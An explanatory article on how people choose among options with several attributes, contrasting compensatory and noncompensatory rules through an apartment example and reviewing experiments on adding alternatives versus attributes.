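# How adding alternatives and adding attributes change the way people choose

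## Two ways a choice can grow, and two ways to simplify it

Multi-attribute choice is the task of picking one option from several that differ in more than one respect that matters. For example, the cheapest apartment is seldom also the nearest, the largest and the quietest. Psychologists have studied how people make such choices since the 1950s, and in the 1970s they began to record the steps that lead to a choice as well as the choice itself. *Adaptive Strategy Selection in Decision Making* (Payne, Bettman and Johnson, 1986) lists among the field's major findings that the same person will weigh good points against bad in one task and refuse to do so in another. The method a person uses depends largely on the task, including its size.

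A choice can grow by gaining options or by gaining facts about each option. According to a long-standing claim, adding options leads people to change the rule they use to choose, while adding facts mainly changes which facts they read or take into account and leaves the rule the same. If the claim is right, it matters to anyone who presents choices to other people, such as a letting agent with a list of apartments or the designer of a system in which a person must approve one of several plans proposed by an AI.

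### The decision table

Researchers represent this kind of choice as a table. Each row is an alternative (one of the options), and each column is an attribute (a property on which every alternative has a score), which much of the literature calls a "dimension". A table with m alternatives and n attributes holds m × n scores. A new alternative adds n scores and a new attribute adds m, so the two additions are equal when the table is square. For example, either one takes a four-by-four table from 16 scores to 20. If people respond differently to the two additions, the amount of information cannot be the whole explanation.

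The table below describes four apartments. Scores run from 0 to 10, and higher is always better, so a high score for rent means a low rent. The weights show how much the tenant cares about each attribute.

| Apartment | Rent (weight 4) | Distance (weight 3) | Size (weight 2) | Quiet (weight 1) | Weighted total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 9 | 9 | 9 | 70 |
| B | 7 | 6 | 5 | 5 | 61 |
| C | 9 | 3 | 7 | 4 | 63 |
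| D | 5 | 8 | 3 | 2 | 52 |

### Rules that trade one score against another

The last column comes from weighted addition. The tenant multiplies each score by the weight of its attribute, adds the products and takes the apartment with the highest total. In symbols, if alternative i has scores x(i,1) to x(i,n) and the attributes have weights w(1) to w(n), its value is

V(i) = w(1)·x(i,1) + w(2)·x(i,2) + … + w(n)·x(i,n).

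For apartment A this gives 4×4 + 3×9 + 2×9 + 1×9 = 70, and A wins although its rent is the worst of the four. The rule is compensatory because a good score on one attribute can make up for a bad score on another. The weights work as exchange rates, so one point of rent is worth four points of quiet. A would still win with a rent score of 3, by 66 to C's 63, but C would overtake it if that score fell to 2.

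Payne and colleagues judge simpler rules against weighted addition because it uses every score and every weight. It also takes a lot of effort, since the tenant has to read 16 scores, do 16 multiplications and keep four totals in mind. Peron (2007), in *The effects of task demands and cognitive resources on information acquisition*, adds that trade-offs are also unpleasant, because each means giving up something one wants. The tenant can save some effort by dropping the weights and adding the raw scores, and the rule is still compensatory. A then gets 31, B and C get 23 each, and D gets 18. This equal-weight rule assumes that a point counts the same on every attribute, which is easier to accept for scores out of ten than for euros, minutes and square metres.

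### Rules that let one bad score settle the matter

Under a noncompensatory rule, a bad score on one attribute can eliminate an alternative, whatever its other scores. The simplest is the conjunctive rule, under which the tenant sets a minimum for every attribute and keeps only the apartments that meet all of them. If every minimum is 5, only B passes. A falls one point short on rent and would be rejected even if its other three scores were tens. Satisficing, an idea Herbert Simon introduced in 1955, applies the same minimums to one alternative at a time and stops at the first that passes. Working down the table, the tenant would reject A, choose B and never look at C or D. When more than one alternative would pass, the order of the list can determine which one is chosen.

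Elimination by aspects compares alternatives one attribute at a time. Tversky (1972) proposed it as a general theory of choice in *Elimination by aspects*. An aspect is something that an alternative either has or lacks. It can be a cutoff on a continuous attribute, such as rent below a certain amount (Kohli and Jedidi, 2015, *Error Theory for Elimination by Aspects*). The person picks an aspect, drops every alternative that lacks it, and repeats this with other aspects until one alternative is left. In the version Payne and colleagues use, the person starts with the most important attribute.

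With a cutoff of 5, a chooser who starts with rent eliminates apartment A first because its rent score is only 4, even though A has the highest weighted total. The chooser then eliminates C on distance and D on size, and picks B without considering quiet.

In Tversky's own version, the person picks each aspect with a probability proportional to its weight. In the apartment table, this makes no difference at a cutoff of 5, because B passes on every attribute and survives any order. At a cutoff of 6, the order matters. Suppose the aspects carry the weights of their attributes, so that rent comes first 40% of the time, distance 30%, size 20% and quiet 10%. Across all possible sequences, B is chosen about 41% of the time, A about 33% and C about 26%, while D is never chosen. But in a passage that Kohli and Jedidi quote, Tversky describes the process at any given moment as entirely deterministic,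 with the probabilities reflecting different states of mind at different moments.

Part of the appeal of elimination by aspects was how it handled near-duplicates. Kohli and Jedidi work through an example from the economist Gérard Debreu. A person who slightly prefers Beethoven to Debussy is choosing between a recording of a Beethoven symphony and one of a Debussy suite, and picks the Beethoven a little more than half the time. The shop then adds a second, equally good recording of the same symphony. Under elimination by aspects, the two Beethoven recordings split the Beethoven share, so each is chosen a little more than a quarter of the time, while Debussy keeps almost half and becomes the most likely purchase. The person's rule and weights haven't changed, so a researcher who adds alternatives and sees choices shift cannot conclude from the choices alone that the rule has changed.

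The lexicographic rule is simpler still. The tenant takes the apartment that is best on the most important attribute, turning to the next attribute only to break a tie. If that attribute is rent, the tenant takes C, which scores 9. A looser form of the rule treats small differences as ties, which can make preferences circular. Suppose the tenant treats rents up to two points apart as equal and then chooses by distance. The tenant prefers B to C on distance and D to B on distance, but C to D on rent. Tversky (1969), in *Intransitivity of Preferences*, showed that under the right conditions people produce circles like this consistently and predictably.

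Many real choices combine compensatory and noncompensatory rules. In screening, a person first removes some alternatives by a noncompensatory rule and then compares the rest more carefully. Payne and colleagues modelled a combination that they and others had seen people use, in which a person eliminates by aspects until no more than three alternatives remain and then applies weighted addition. For the apartments, the rent cutoff of 5 removes A, and C has the highest total of the remaining three. This tenant's rule is noncompensatory in the first stage and compensatory in the second.

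### Reading less under the same rule

A tenant can also simplify by keeping the same rule but applying it to fewer attributes. Suppose the tenant ignores quiet and uses weighted addition on the other three attributes. The totals become 61 for A, 59 for C, 56 for B and 50 for D. A still ranks first, and the tenant has read a quarter less. Reading or weighting only some attributes, whatever rule then combines them, is called selective attention.

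Selective attention can be harmless when the attribute left out has little weight. But suppose the tenant ignores size as well. With only rent and distance in the sum, B has 46, C has 45, D has 44 and A has 43. The best apartment on the full table is now the worst, and the tenant chooses B, as under elimination by aspects. Elimination removed A because its rent score of 4 fell below a cutoff. In the shortened sum, a good distance score can still make up for a poor rent score, and A loses because the tenant has ignored two attributes on which it was strong. Raising A's distance score by one point, to 10, would bring its total to 46, level with B, but elimination would still remove A because of its rent.

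Payne (1982) organizes *Contingent Decision Behavior*, his review of the early research, around this separation. Following the psychologists Hillel Einhorn and Robin Hogarth, he divides a decision into acquiring information, evaluating it and learning from the result. A feature of the task may change which information a person attends to or the rule the person uses to combine it. Only a change in the rule counts as a strategy change in the sense the claim needs. Research on time pressure makes a similar distinction. Payne and colleagues use "filtration" to mean that a hurried person processes only the most important information, and they distinguish this from switching to an easier rule and from simply working faster.

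If the tenant ignores everything except rent, weighted addition and the lexicographic rule both select C. There is no other attribute to trade against rent, so both rules describe the tenant's behaviour equally well. The claim that extra attributes leave the rule intact is therefore most informative when people still consider at least two attributes. Extra attributes can still do harm even if the rule stays the same, because applying it to the wrong attributes can lead to a poor apartment. Payne judged in 1982 that the evidence for a change of rule was strong for added alternatives and weaker for added attributes.

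### Observing a choice

Different procedures can lead people to choose the same apartment, so researchers have used three methods to observe more than the final choice. The first is an information board, a decision table with its scores covered. The participant uncovers the scores one by one, and the researcher records which ones and in what order. Peron used Mouselab, a computer version that Payne and his collaborators developed, in which the participant opens boxes on a screen with a mouse. The second method is thinking aloud. Participants say whatever comes to mind as they choose, and the researcher later sorts their remarks. For example, "too expensive, that one's out" counts as a sign of elimination. The third is eye tracking, in which the scores are left uncovered and the researcher records where the participant looks.

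Boards and eye trackers record how a person searches, and the experiments often use two measures of that search. Depth of search is the share of the available information that the person looks at. Variability of search is how unequally the person's looks are spread over the alternatives. The apartment example shows why researchers wanted both measures. The next table assumes that the tenant reads each needed score once and stops reading about an apartment as soon as it is ruled out.

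| Procedure | Scores read, of 16 | Scores read for A, B, C, D | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted addition | 16 | 4, 4, 4, 4 | A |
| Weighted addition, ignoring quiet | 12 | 3, 3, 3, 3 | A |
| Weighted addition, ignoring size and quiet | 8 | 2, 2, 2, 2 | B |
| Elimination by aspects, cutoff 5 | 9 | 1, 3, 2, 3 | B |
| Conjunctive rule, minimum 5 | 10 | 1, 4, 2, 3 | B |
| Screening on rent, then weighted addition | 13 | 1, 4, 4, 4 | C |
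| Lexicographic rule | 4 | 1, 1, 1, 1 | C |

Elimination by aspects takes nine scores and weighted addition without size and quiet takes eight, so depth alone hardly separates them. Variability does, because someone who adds up two attributes reads the same amount about every apartment, while someone who eliminates reads one fact about A and three about B. Researchers therefore often take an uneven search as the mark of a noncompensatory rule. The order in which a person reads the scores also helps. Payne and colleagues call processing alternative-based when a person reads several scores of one alternative before moving to the next, as weighted addition suggests, and attribute-based when the person first compares several alternatives on one attribute, as in elimination by aspects. Whether a rule allows trade-offs is a separate question from the order of reading, because a tenant can apply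 the conjunctive rule one apartment at a time and still allow none. Someone using the lexicographic rule also allows no trade-offs but reads equally little about each apartment, so inferring the rule from the search can lead to mistakes.

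## Experiments that varied both numbers

A single search record can mislead a researcher about the rule behind it. Taking the same measure on tables of different sizes is more informative, because it shows whether something changed as the table grew. To learn which addition caused the change, the researcher has to vary alternatives and attributes separately. The usual way is a factorial design, in which every number of alternatives appears with every number of attributes. A small version with apartments needs four tables, which hold these numbers of scores:

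| | 4 attributes | 8 attributes |
|---|---|---|
| 4 apartments | 16 | 32 |
| 8 apartments | 32 | 64 |

The two tables with 32 scores give the most direct test, because they hold the same amount of information. If the claim is right, people should use elimination more when there are eight apartments and skip attributes more when there are eight attributes. The table with 64 scores can show whether extra attributes push people towards elimination in a long list, even if they don't change the rule people use in a short one.

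### Payne's apartments

In *Task Complexity and Contingent Processing in Decision Making* (1976), Payne had participants choose among apartments and varied the number of apartments and the number of attributes. He recorded what they looked up on an information board and asked them to think aloud. They used compensatory rules to choose between two apartments, but turned to rules such as elimination by aspects or the conjunctive rule when there were more.

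Nearly all of the 1976 participants stopped letting good scores make up for bad ones. Payne's 1982 review gives the count as 17 of 18. In a later experiment with gambles, which Payne ran with Myron Braunstein, only 14 of 25 participants made the same change, so the size of the effect may depend heavily on what people are choosing. In both experiments, participants also differed widely in whether they read by alternative or by attribute. According to Peron, some of the 1976 participants searched more by attribute as the list grew, while others searched more by alternative.

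Payne found no evidence that adding attributes changed people's underlying strategy, but the sample was only 18 people. If one person in ten changed strategy when attributes were added, a random sample of 18 would include no such person about one time in seven. The experiment makes it unlikely that adding attributes affects as many people as adding apartments does, but it could have missed a less common effect.

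Peron quotes the share of available information that participants looked at in three of the 1976 conditions. The last two columns below convert those shares into numbers of scores.

| Apartments × attributes | Share looked at | Scores looked at | Scores per apartment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 × 4 | 84.5% | about 7 of 8 | 3.4 of 4 |
| 4 × 4 | 79.2% | about 13 of 16 | 3.2 of 4 |
| 8 × 8 | 47.9% | about 31 of 64 | 3.8 of 8 |

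Increasing the number of apartments from two to four, with four attributes each, lowered the share by only about five percentage points. The large drop came between the four-by-four and eight-by-eight tables, where both numbers doubled, so these figures cannot show which increase was responsible. People looked at more than twice as many scores in the eight-by-eight table as in the four-by-four one, and at slightly more scores per apartment.

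Peron takes the drop to about half as a sign that people were using noncompensatory rules more. This is plausible, but someone who used weighted addition on four of the eight attributes and ignored the rest would also look at exactly half the table. Showing that people changed rules therefore requires the other evidence Payne collected, on how evenly they read and what they said while choosing.

### A replication with a third factor

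Richard Olshavsky repeated and extended Payne's experiment in 1979, in a paper with the same main title. He had 40 participants and varied the number of alternatives, the number of attributes and the complexity of the attributes, each at two levels. He included complexity because a table can become harder without becoming larger. For example, the rent and the terms of a lease each fill one column, but the terms take more effort to understand and compare.

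When there were more alternatives, Olshavsky's participants first screened them by a noncompensatory rule and then compared the rest by a compensatory one. This refines the 1976 result, since people who begin by eliminating alternatives may still make trade-offs among those that remain.

When there were more attributes, participants gave some of them much more weight than others. Payne summarizes this as more selective processing of the attributes, with no change in the choice rule. On this evidence, adding alternatives and adding attributes both change how people choose, but in different ways. This is a stronger finding than detecting an effect only for alternatives.

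How much the responses differ depends on how unequal the weights become. Suppose the tenant, faced with too many facts, puts a weight of 8 on rent, 1 on distance, 1 on size and nothing on quiet. The totals are then 82 for C, 67 for B, 51 for D and 50 for A, so A drops from first place to last. The tenant is still using weighted addition, but no improvement in A's other attributes could make up for its rent. Even with perfect tens for distance and size, A would total only 52. The same is true under a noncompensatory rule, so a researcher who saw only the choices might well conclude that the tenant had started eliminating options by rent.

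Much of this research treats the equal-weight rule and weighted addition as separate strategies, so a person who moves from one to the other has, in a narrow sense, changed strategy. Both rules are compensatory, however, because they allow trade-offs between attributes. The claim that people keep "the same rule" when attributes are added therefore holds up better if it means that they keep using compensatory rules than if it means that they process the table in exactly the same way.

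### Where the change sets in

Lussier and Olshavsky, also in 1979, found that participants used a compensatory rule to choose among three brands but screened when there were more. This shows that people do not always start screening as soon as a third option appears.

The 1976 apartment experiment showed a similar pattern. Peron describes participants as still using mostly compensatory strategies in the four-by-four condition and moving away from them in the eight-by-eight condition. The two experiments suggest that most people can weigh three or four options against one another and that screening becomes common somewhere above that. The exact number probably varies with the product, the person and how the information is presented, so neither experiment establishes a fixed limit.

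### More candidates, fewer attributes

A study of hiring decisions casts doubt on the idea that adding alternatives changes only the rule people use, while adding attributes changes only what they attend to. In *The impact of task complexity on information use in multi‐attribute decision making*, Timmermans (1993) had 48 participants choose the most suitable candidate for a job, and varied both the number of candidates and the number of attributes describing them. She classified the rules participants used and the judgments they made while deciding.

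As the number of candidates rose, participants used elimination strategies more, as in the earlier experiments. They also used fewer attributes to evaluate the candidates and referred to each candidate less often on average. People who eliminate candidates can be expected to use fewer attributes, because a candidate rejected on experience need not be judged on references or salary. A fall in the number of attributes used is therefore poor evidence, by itself, that people are still using the same rule.

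The kinds of judgment participants made fit a two-stage process. Timmermans found that they most often compared a candidate's score with an absolute standard, as when an employer decides that three years of experience is enough without checking how much the other candidates have. They did this more at the beginning than towards the end. Both the conjunctive rule and elimination by aspects require judging against a standard, whereas comparing two candidates with each other makes more sense once the list is short.

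Some of her other results fit less well with the idea that people choose by eliminating candidates. Most judgments were positive, although the positive share fell as the problems became more complex and as the decision went on. Participants also made significantly more judgments, especially positive ones, about the candidate they finally chose. Some may have been building a case for a favourite. Like elimination, this would make their search uneven, so a researcher could overestimate how much they eliminated.

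Timmermans links the rise in elimination to the number of candidates. Her summary of the findings mentions no similar effect for the number of attributes, so the study is better evidence that adding alternatives increases elimination than that adding attributes does.

### When the whole table grows

Several researchers have treated the number of alternatives and the number of attributes together as one variable, task size. In *The Effects of Task Size and Similarity on the Decision Behavior of Bank Loan Officers*, Biggs, Bedard and colleagues (1985) examined whether experts also change their methods with the task, since most earlier work had looked at consumers. They used information boards and thinking aloud to observe eleven experienced loan officers choosing among companies that had applied for loans. The officers' behavior was consistent with more use of noncompensatory rules as the task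 grew.

Biggs and colleagues define task size as the number of alternatives, the number of dimensions or both, and they report a single result for size. Peron cites the experiment both as evidence that more alternatives change people's strategies and, with a 1987 study by Sundstrom, as evidence that more attributes increase the use of noncompensatory rules. If her second reading is right, the loan officers' results contradict those of Payne and Olshavsky. An experiment with eleven officers and a combined measure of size is not enough to overturn the earlier results, but it is a reason to keep the question open.

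Biggs and colleagues also saw the loan officers use compensatory rules more when the companies' profiles were similar, which is the opposite of the effect of increasing size. When size and similarity both varied, the officers adapted as if they dealt with one and then the other. Adding an alternative can change both, because the new option may closely resemble the existing ones or differ sharply from them. Two experiments that each add four options could therefore get different results without either being wrong about the effect of number.

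In her first study, Peron increased the number of alternatives and the number of attributes together. Thirty-six students chose hotels from tables with four hotels and four attributes or with eight of each. She gave every hotel in a table the same total score, so the choice depended on which attributes a student cared about. She kept the two numbers equal because having more of one than the other can itself affect how people search.

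That concern applies to every factorial design. In the apartment version at the start of this section, the two lopsided tables, eight rows by four columns and four rows by eight columns, best separate the claim from a simple effect of quantity. A researcher can keep the table's shape constant or vary the numbers of rows and columns separately, but not both. Peron's choice gives a cleaner test of whether a bigger task leads people to economize, but it can't show whether added alternatives or added attributes make them do it.

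Peron's standard for economizing is also broad. The large table held four times as many scores as the small one, so she counted students as economizing if they took less than four times as long or looked up less than four times as much. Students could meet that standard by reading faster or skipping attributes, without changing their decision rule. Her eight studies also included older adults and experts, and she raised the demands with either larger tables or time pressure. She concluded that people adopt more economical strategies as demands rise. This conclusion is compatible with the claim about alternatives and attributes, but it would be equally compatible with both additions having the same effect.

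### The cost of each addition under a fixed rule

A Japanese experiment assigned each of 208 university students one of four decision rules, rather than observing which rule they picked, and measured how long they took to choose and how they felt about the choice. The rules were simple addition, the additive-difference rule, the conjunctive rule and the lexicographic rule. The additive-difference rule is compensatory because a person compares two alternatives attribute by attribute and adds up the differences. Each student chose from 4 or 10 alternatives with 4 or 10 attributes, which made 16 combinations of rule and table size, with an average of 13 students in each.

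Extra alternatives lengthened the decision and increased the sense of information load under all four rules. Extra attributes did the same under every rule except the lexicographic one. This is to be expected, since a person using the lexicographic rule turns to a second attribute only to break a tie, so six more attributes add almost no work. Someone using the conjunctive rule has another minimum to check for each added attribute. However, the students who used the lexicographic rule felt more uncertain than the others.

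Because the researchers imposed the rules, the experiment does not show which one the students would have chosen in a larger table. It does show that extra attributes add effort for a person who keeps using a compensatory rule, and that switching to the lexicographic rule would save some of it. If people keep their rule when attributes are added, as Olshavsky found, the reason cannot be that switching would save them no effort.

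### Overload and missed information

Consumer researchers varied the same two numbers to answer a different question, whether shoppers can have too much information. In *Brand Choice Behavior as a Function of Information Load*, Jacoby, Speller and Berning (1974) varied the number of brands and the amount of information about each in an experiment with 192 housewives. Their results tended to support the idea that consumers can use only a limited amount of information effectively. Naresh Malhotra later found that his respondents experienced overload with 10 or more alternatives, or with 15 or more attributes.

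These experiments measure the burden of a choice or how well people cope with it. They don't show which decision rule people use, since a person may be overloaded under any rule, but they help in interpreting the other experiments. Malhotra's figures suggest that people can handle more added attributes than added alternatives before they are overloaded, though enough of either will overload them. These thresholds are well above the three or four alternatives at which the evidence for compensatory choice is strongest, so people may begin to screen long before they feel overwhelmed. Peron cautions against applying thresholds from one procedure to another. Her students could see only one score at a time and had to remember the rest, which she expected to strain them with fewer alternatives and attributes.

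*Influence of non-attendance on choices with varying complexity (2018)* reports two experiments in the United States, with 109 and 117 participants, that varied both the number of product attributes and the number of alternatives, and used eye tracking to see which information people never looked at. They were discrete choice experiments, in which people make a series of choices among described products and researchers infer from these choices how much each attribute matters. The results suggest that participants ignored some attributes, and the analysis treats not looking at an attribute separately from not looking at an alternative.

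The usual contrast does not cover a shopper who never looks at the sixth product. The shopper has removed that product from the choice without applying a cutoff, so this is not elimination by aspects. The shopper has not left out an attribute either. A researcher who measures only how unevenly the shopper reads could mistake the unread product for strong evidence of a noncompensatory rule.

### The results side by side

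The table lists the experiments that recorded which rule or strategy people used, or how much effort it took to use one. Each row gives the effect of adding either alternatives or attributes.

| Experiment | Participants and task | What grew | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payne, 1976 | 18 people, apartments | Alternatives | 17 of 18 moved from compensatory to noncompensatory rules |
| Payne, 1976 | 18 people, apartments | Attributes | No evidence of a change in strategy |
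| Olshavsky, 1979 | 40 people | Alternatives | Noncompensatory screening, then compensatory comparison |
| Olshavsky, 1979 | 40 people | Attributes | Same rule, with more unequal weights |
| Lussier and Olshavsky, 1979 | Choices among brands | Alternatives | Compensatory rule with three brands, screening with more |
| Timmermans | 48 people, job candidates | Alternatives | More elimination and fewer attributes used |
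| Biggs and colleagues | 11 loan officers, loan applicants | Task size | More use of noncompensatory rules |
| Peron, first study | 36 students, hotels | Both together | A test of economy in general, with the two effects combined |
| Japanese experiment | 208 students with assigned rules | Alternatives | More time and perceived load under all four rules |
| Japanese experiment | 208 students with assigned rules | Attributes | More time and perceived load, except under the lexicographic rule |

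### Payne's verdict in 1982

When Payne reviewed the field in 1982, he could draw on only the earliest of these experiments. He assessed the hypothesis that a more complex task changes how people evaluate and choose. He called it "strongly supported" when the number of alternatives changed, but wrote that there was "less support" for it when the number of dimensions changed.

That verdict rested on more evidence about alternatives than about attributes. Payne's 1976 experiment, his experiment with Braunstein, and Olshavsky's experiment all agreed on the effect of alternatives. For the effect of attributes on the rule, Payne had only his own experiment and Olshavsky's, and neither had found a change. "Less support" is a mild but fair description, since two small experiments that fail to find an effect cannot establish that there is none. Kerstholt later reported a result that went against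 the pattern.

Citing other studies, Payne reported that more information about each alternative made people's responses more variable and their choices worse, but made them more confident in their judgment. He suggested that selective reading might explain the variability and the poorer choices. For example, a tenant who skips different attributes on different days can end up choosing different apartments, even with the same decision rule.

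Payne also noted that the evidence on attributes came from choices without explicit risk. Gambles gain facts differently. If a simple gamble offers an amount of money with some probability and otherwise nothing, replacing the "nothing" with a second amount adds one more fact to consider. Other researchers had speculated that even this small addition would affect how people choose. Payne suggested that people might simplify complicated gambles by lumping together all outcomes that fall short of a target. He had some support for that idea but thought it needed more research.

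## What people do when alternatives are added

Payne judged that the evidence was stronger for added alternatives than for added attributes. Suppose the tenant's list grows from four apartments to eight. The tenant still gives the same weights to the same four attributes, but doesn't want to calculate eight weighted totals.

| Apartment | Rent (weight 4) | Distance (weight 3) | Size (weight 2) | Quiet (weight 1) | Weighted total | What happens |
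|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 9 | 9 | 9 | 70 | Out on rent |
| B | 7 | 6 | 5 | 5 | 61 | Compared, third |
| C | 9 | 3 | 7 | 4 | 63 | Out on distance |
| D | 5 | 8 | 3 | 2 | 52 | Out on rent |
| E | 8 | 7 | 4 | 6 | 67 | Chosen |
| F | 6 | 7 | 8 | 3 | 64 | Compared, second |
| G | 3 | 10 | 8 | 7 | 65 | Out on rent |
| H | 9 | 2 | 3 | 8 | 56 | Out on distance |

The tenant first sets a cutoff of 6 for rent, which removes A, D and G. Five apartments are still too many to compare, so the tenant applies the same cutoff to distance, which removes C and H. The tenant then reads the size and quiet scores of the remaining three, works out their totals, and chooses E, which has the highest total.

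Another tenant might keep eliminating until only one apartment is left. A size cutoff of 6 would remove B and E, leaving F. A tenant could therefore end up with E or F, depending on when they stop eliminating.

### What each step loses

The tenant removed A, the best apartment in the full table, in the first round. The loss is only three points, but the tenant can't know that because they have read only A's rent.

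The attribute a tenant checks first affects which apartments remain, because no apartment scores 6 or more on all four. A tenant who started with size would have removed E at once and kept A. People may also start with whatever is easiest to see, even if it isn't what matters most to them. *Candidate Set Size and Voting Behavior* (Haruhara, 2026) cites a survey experiment on the streets of Brazil in which people were more likely to vote for a candidate of their own race when choosing among 12 candidates instead of 3. Voters can see a candidate's race without looking anything up. *Changing her ways* (Lenton and Stewart, 2008) describes a similar pattern in speed dating, where people at larger events converged more on the same few partners. They may have relied more on looks, but the paper calls the evidence for this indirect.

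Setting a cutoff involves a tradeoff between keeping apartments like A and shortening the list quickly. A rent cutoff of 4 would have kept A but left five apartments after the second round. A cutoff of 8 would have left three after one round, but A would not have been among them. Any cutoff also ignores how far an apartment falls short, so D, which missed the rent cutoff by one point, was eliminated just like G, which missed it by three.

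People may screen options less rigidly. *A Minimal Model of Bounded Trade-Off Screening in Multi-Attribute Choice* (2026) proposes that they screen by the balance between gains and losses, without working out a full total. Under such a rule, A's short distance and large size might make up for its rent. Someone who drops options early may therefore still be making some trade-offs.

A further loss appears only if the chosen apartment becomes unavailable. Payne points out that elimination doesn't necessarily rank the alternatives, so it may not identify a second-best option. Suppose the tenant has eliminated every apartment but F, and the landlord then lets F to someone else. B and E were both eliminated in the last round, and the procedure gives no reason to prefer one over the other. The order of elimination isn't a reliable ranking either, because A was eliminated in the first round and is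 the best of all eight. Jedidi and Kohli observe that when consumers screen products, the screening separates alternatives only into acceptable and unacceptable ones.

Comparing the last three by weighted addition partly solves this problem. If E is taken, the tenant can turn to F, which came second. But A and G, which the tenant already rejected, both have higher totals than F. Payne suggests that when a preferred option may become unavailable, a person might expect to save effort by using a more compensatory rule from the start. A tenant who had worked out all eight totals would know to call about A first, then E, then G.

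How much a buyer loses by screening depends on how the attributes go together. Ding, Gaskin and Hauser (2009) argue that it can be rational to eliminate most products by a conjunctive rule and compare the rest by a compensatory one, because this balances the effort of searching against the value of the final choice. Buyers can also rely on regularities in the market. For example, cars with large engines tend to be fast and use a lot of fuel, so a buyer who knows the engine size can skip some of the other facts. But apartments A and G have high rents and good scores on everything else, so a rent cutoff removes them even though their other attributes might justify the price.

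### Options that people never examine

In a long list, people may never look at some options, whereas even a strict eliminator looks at each apartment once. *Pairwise Beats All-at-Once* (2026) summarizes a 2011 experiment by Reutskaja and colleagues in which people chose under extreme time pressure. Participants searched faster and saw more items when the set was larger. But at first they searched more or less at random with respect to value, so they were no more likely to see a good item than a bad one.

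Haruhara looked for a similar effect where people had much more time, in 165 municipal assembly elections in Tokyo between 1987 and 2023. Before each election, households receive a pamphlet about the candidates, and a lottery decides who appears on which page. Candidates on the front page are about 4 percentage points more likely to win than those on the inside pages. Haruhara estimates that each additional candidate, by making the pamphlet longer, increases this advantage by 0.32 percentage points. The advantage of being on the back page did not grow significantly with more candidates.

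Voters can keep the pamphlet at home for days, so a rush at the polling place can't easily explain the result. The result is consistent with voters not reading to the end of the list, including those who choose the first acceptable candidate. Stopping early simplifies a long list, but the election results don't show whether voters applied any cutoffs.

The estimate also can't show whether voters change their behavior gradually as candidates are added. In Ota City, one of the municipalities, the pamphlet has two pages for 13 to 24 candidates and four pages for 25 to 48, so the 25th candidate doubles its length and the 26th adds no pages. An average effect per candidate doesn't capture these jumps.

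### Gambles and computer systems

The change of rule was much less common in Payne and Braunstein's 1978 experiment, which used sets of two, four and eight gambles. There, 14 of 25 people changed rules, compared with 17 of 18 in the 1976 apartment study. If the true rates were equal, a gap this wide would arise less than one time in a hundred, so it is probably not due to chance.

One likely cause is that the attributes of a gamble depend on each other. A tenant can reject an apartment for its rent alone, but a 10% chance of winning is hard to judge without knowing the prize. Payne reports that Rosen and Rosenkoetter found that people read more by alternative when the attributes were interdependent, as in gambles. Interdependence makes a cutoff on a single attribute less attractive, even in a long list.

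Payne and Braunstein also found that people shifted somewhat towards reading attribute by attribute as the number of gambles rose. Payne describes this shift as weaker than the change in decision rule.

In *Numeric and Linguistic Information Representation in Multiattribute Choice*, Stone and Schkade (1989) asked 24 graduate business students to choose among two, four or eight computer information systems. Every system was rated on the same four attributes: cost economy, documentation, ease of use and expandability. Each system's ratings added up to 24, so a student who added the raw ratings would always have found a tie. The students opened boxes in Mouselab to see the ratings, and thought aloud during some of the choices.

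Eliminations made up a larger share of what the students said when they had more systems to choose from. Part of this increase may be arithmetic. A student choosing between two systems can eliminate only one, after reading at most eight different ratings, while a student choosing among eight can eliminate seven after reading at most 32. Someone who read every rating once and announced every elimination would therefore mention more eliminations per reading in the larger set. This makes the students' reading order a useful second piece of evidence.

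Stone and Schkade scored reading order from +1 (every move went to another attribute of the same system) to −1 (every move went to the same attribute of another system). The last column below shows their average scores converted into shares of moves.

| Systems to choose from | Average search score | Moves within one system |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.511 | 76% |
| 4 | 0.346 | 67% |
| 8 | 0.232 | 62% |

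With more systems, the students more often compared them on one attribute at a time, but even with eight they mostly read one system at a time. Stone and Schkade suggest this was because every attribute used the same five ratings, which made the ratings easier to combine.

In half of the choices, the ratings appeared as words from "very poor" to "excellent" instead of numbers. With words, the students' reading order changed much less as the number of systems grew. They also mentioned trade-offs less often than with numbers and eliminations slightly more often, though the latter difference was not statistically significant. The students' remarks therefore don't support the conclusion that verbal ratings keep people from switching to elimination, which reading order alone might suggest.

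Stone and Schkade also varied how similar the systems were. In a distinctive set, one system might have rated 6 on every attribute while another had two tens and two twos. In a similar set, the systems' ratings were about equally spread out. The students took longer and looked up more information when the systems were similar, even when there were only two. They also talked more about which attributes mattered. An added option can therefore make a choice harder by resembling the others as well as by making the list longer.

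### Four, 24 or 64 dating profiles

Most of the experiments so far used tables that researchers had prepared. Lenton and Stewart used a real dating website. They recruited 100 single women from the University of Edinburgh community and randomly assigned each to look at 4, 24 or 64 profiles and choose the man she would most like to contact. Afterwards, the women ticked descriptions of every strategy they had used and said whether they had saved profiles in the site's favorites folder.

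| Strategy or tool | 4 profiles | 24 profiles | 64 profiles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Averaging, weighted or unweighted | 81% | 31% | 41% |
| Most confirming dimensions | 22% | 56% | 41% |
| Elimination by aspects | 39% | 53% | 69% |
| Lexicographic rule | 8% | 9% | 28% |
| Favorites folder | 14% | 69% | 91% |

The share of women who reported elimination by aspects rose with each increase in the number of profiles. Averaging fell sharply between 4 and 24 profiles but was slightly more common at 64 than at 24. Many women with 24 profiles reported using most confirming dimensions, a rule in which a person compares two options on each attribute and keeps the one that is better on more attributes. This rule is compensatory because two small advantages can outweigh one large disadvantage, so women with longer lists had not given up trade-offs altogether.

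The figures for 64 profiles are consistent with women screening the profiles first and then comparing those that remained. The percentages who used elimination and averaging add up to 110%, so at least 10% of the women used both. Nine in ten used the folder, which is convenient for keeping the men who passed the screening. The women also tended to report more strategies when they had more profiles.

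Each profile on the website at first showed only a photograph, a user name, an age and a location, and a woman had to click to see details such as hobbies or career. This may have encouraged the women to reject men on looks. But the site worked the same way for all three groups, so its layout alone can't explain why elimination became more common in the larger sets.

A bigger concern is that the women reported their own strategies. Lenton and Stewart checked these reports against the time each woman took. Women who said they had averaged spent 1.26 minutes per profile, compared with 0.49 for the others, and those who reported elimination spent less time per profile than those who did not. Pooling the three groups weakens this check. Women with only four profiles reported averaging most often and may also have had more patience for each profile, so the length of the list could explain the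 difference in time even if some women misreported their strategies.

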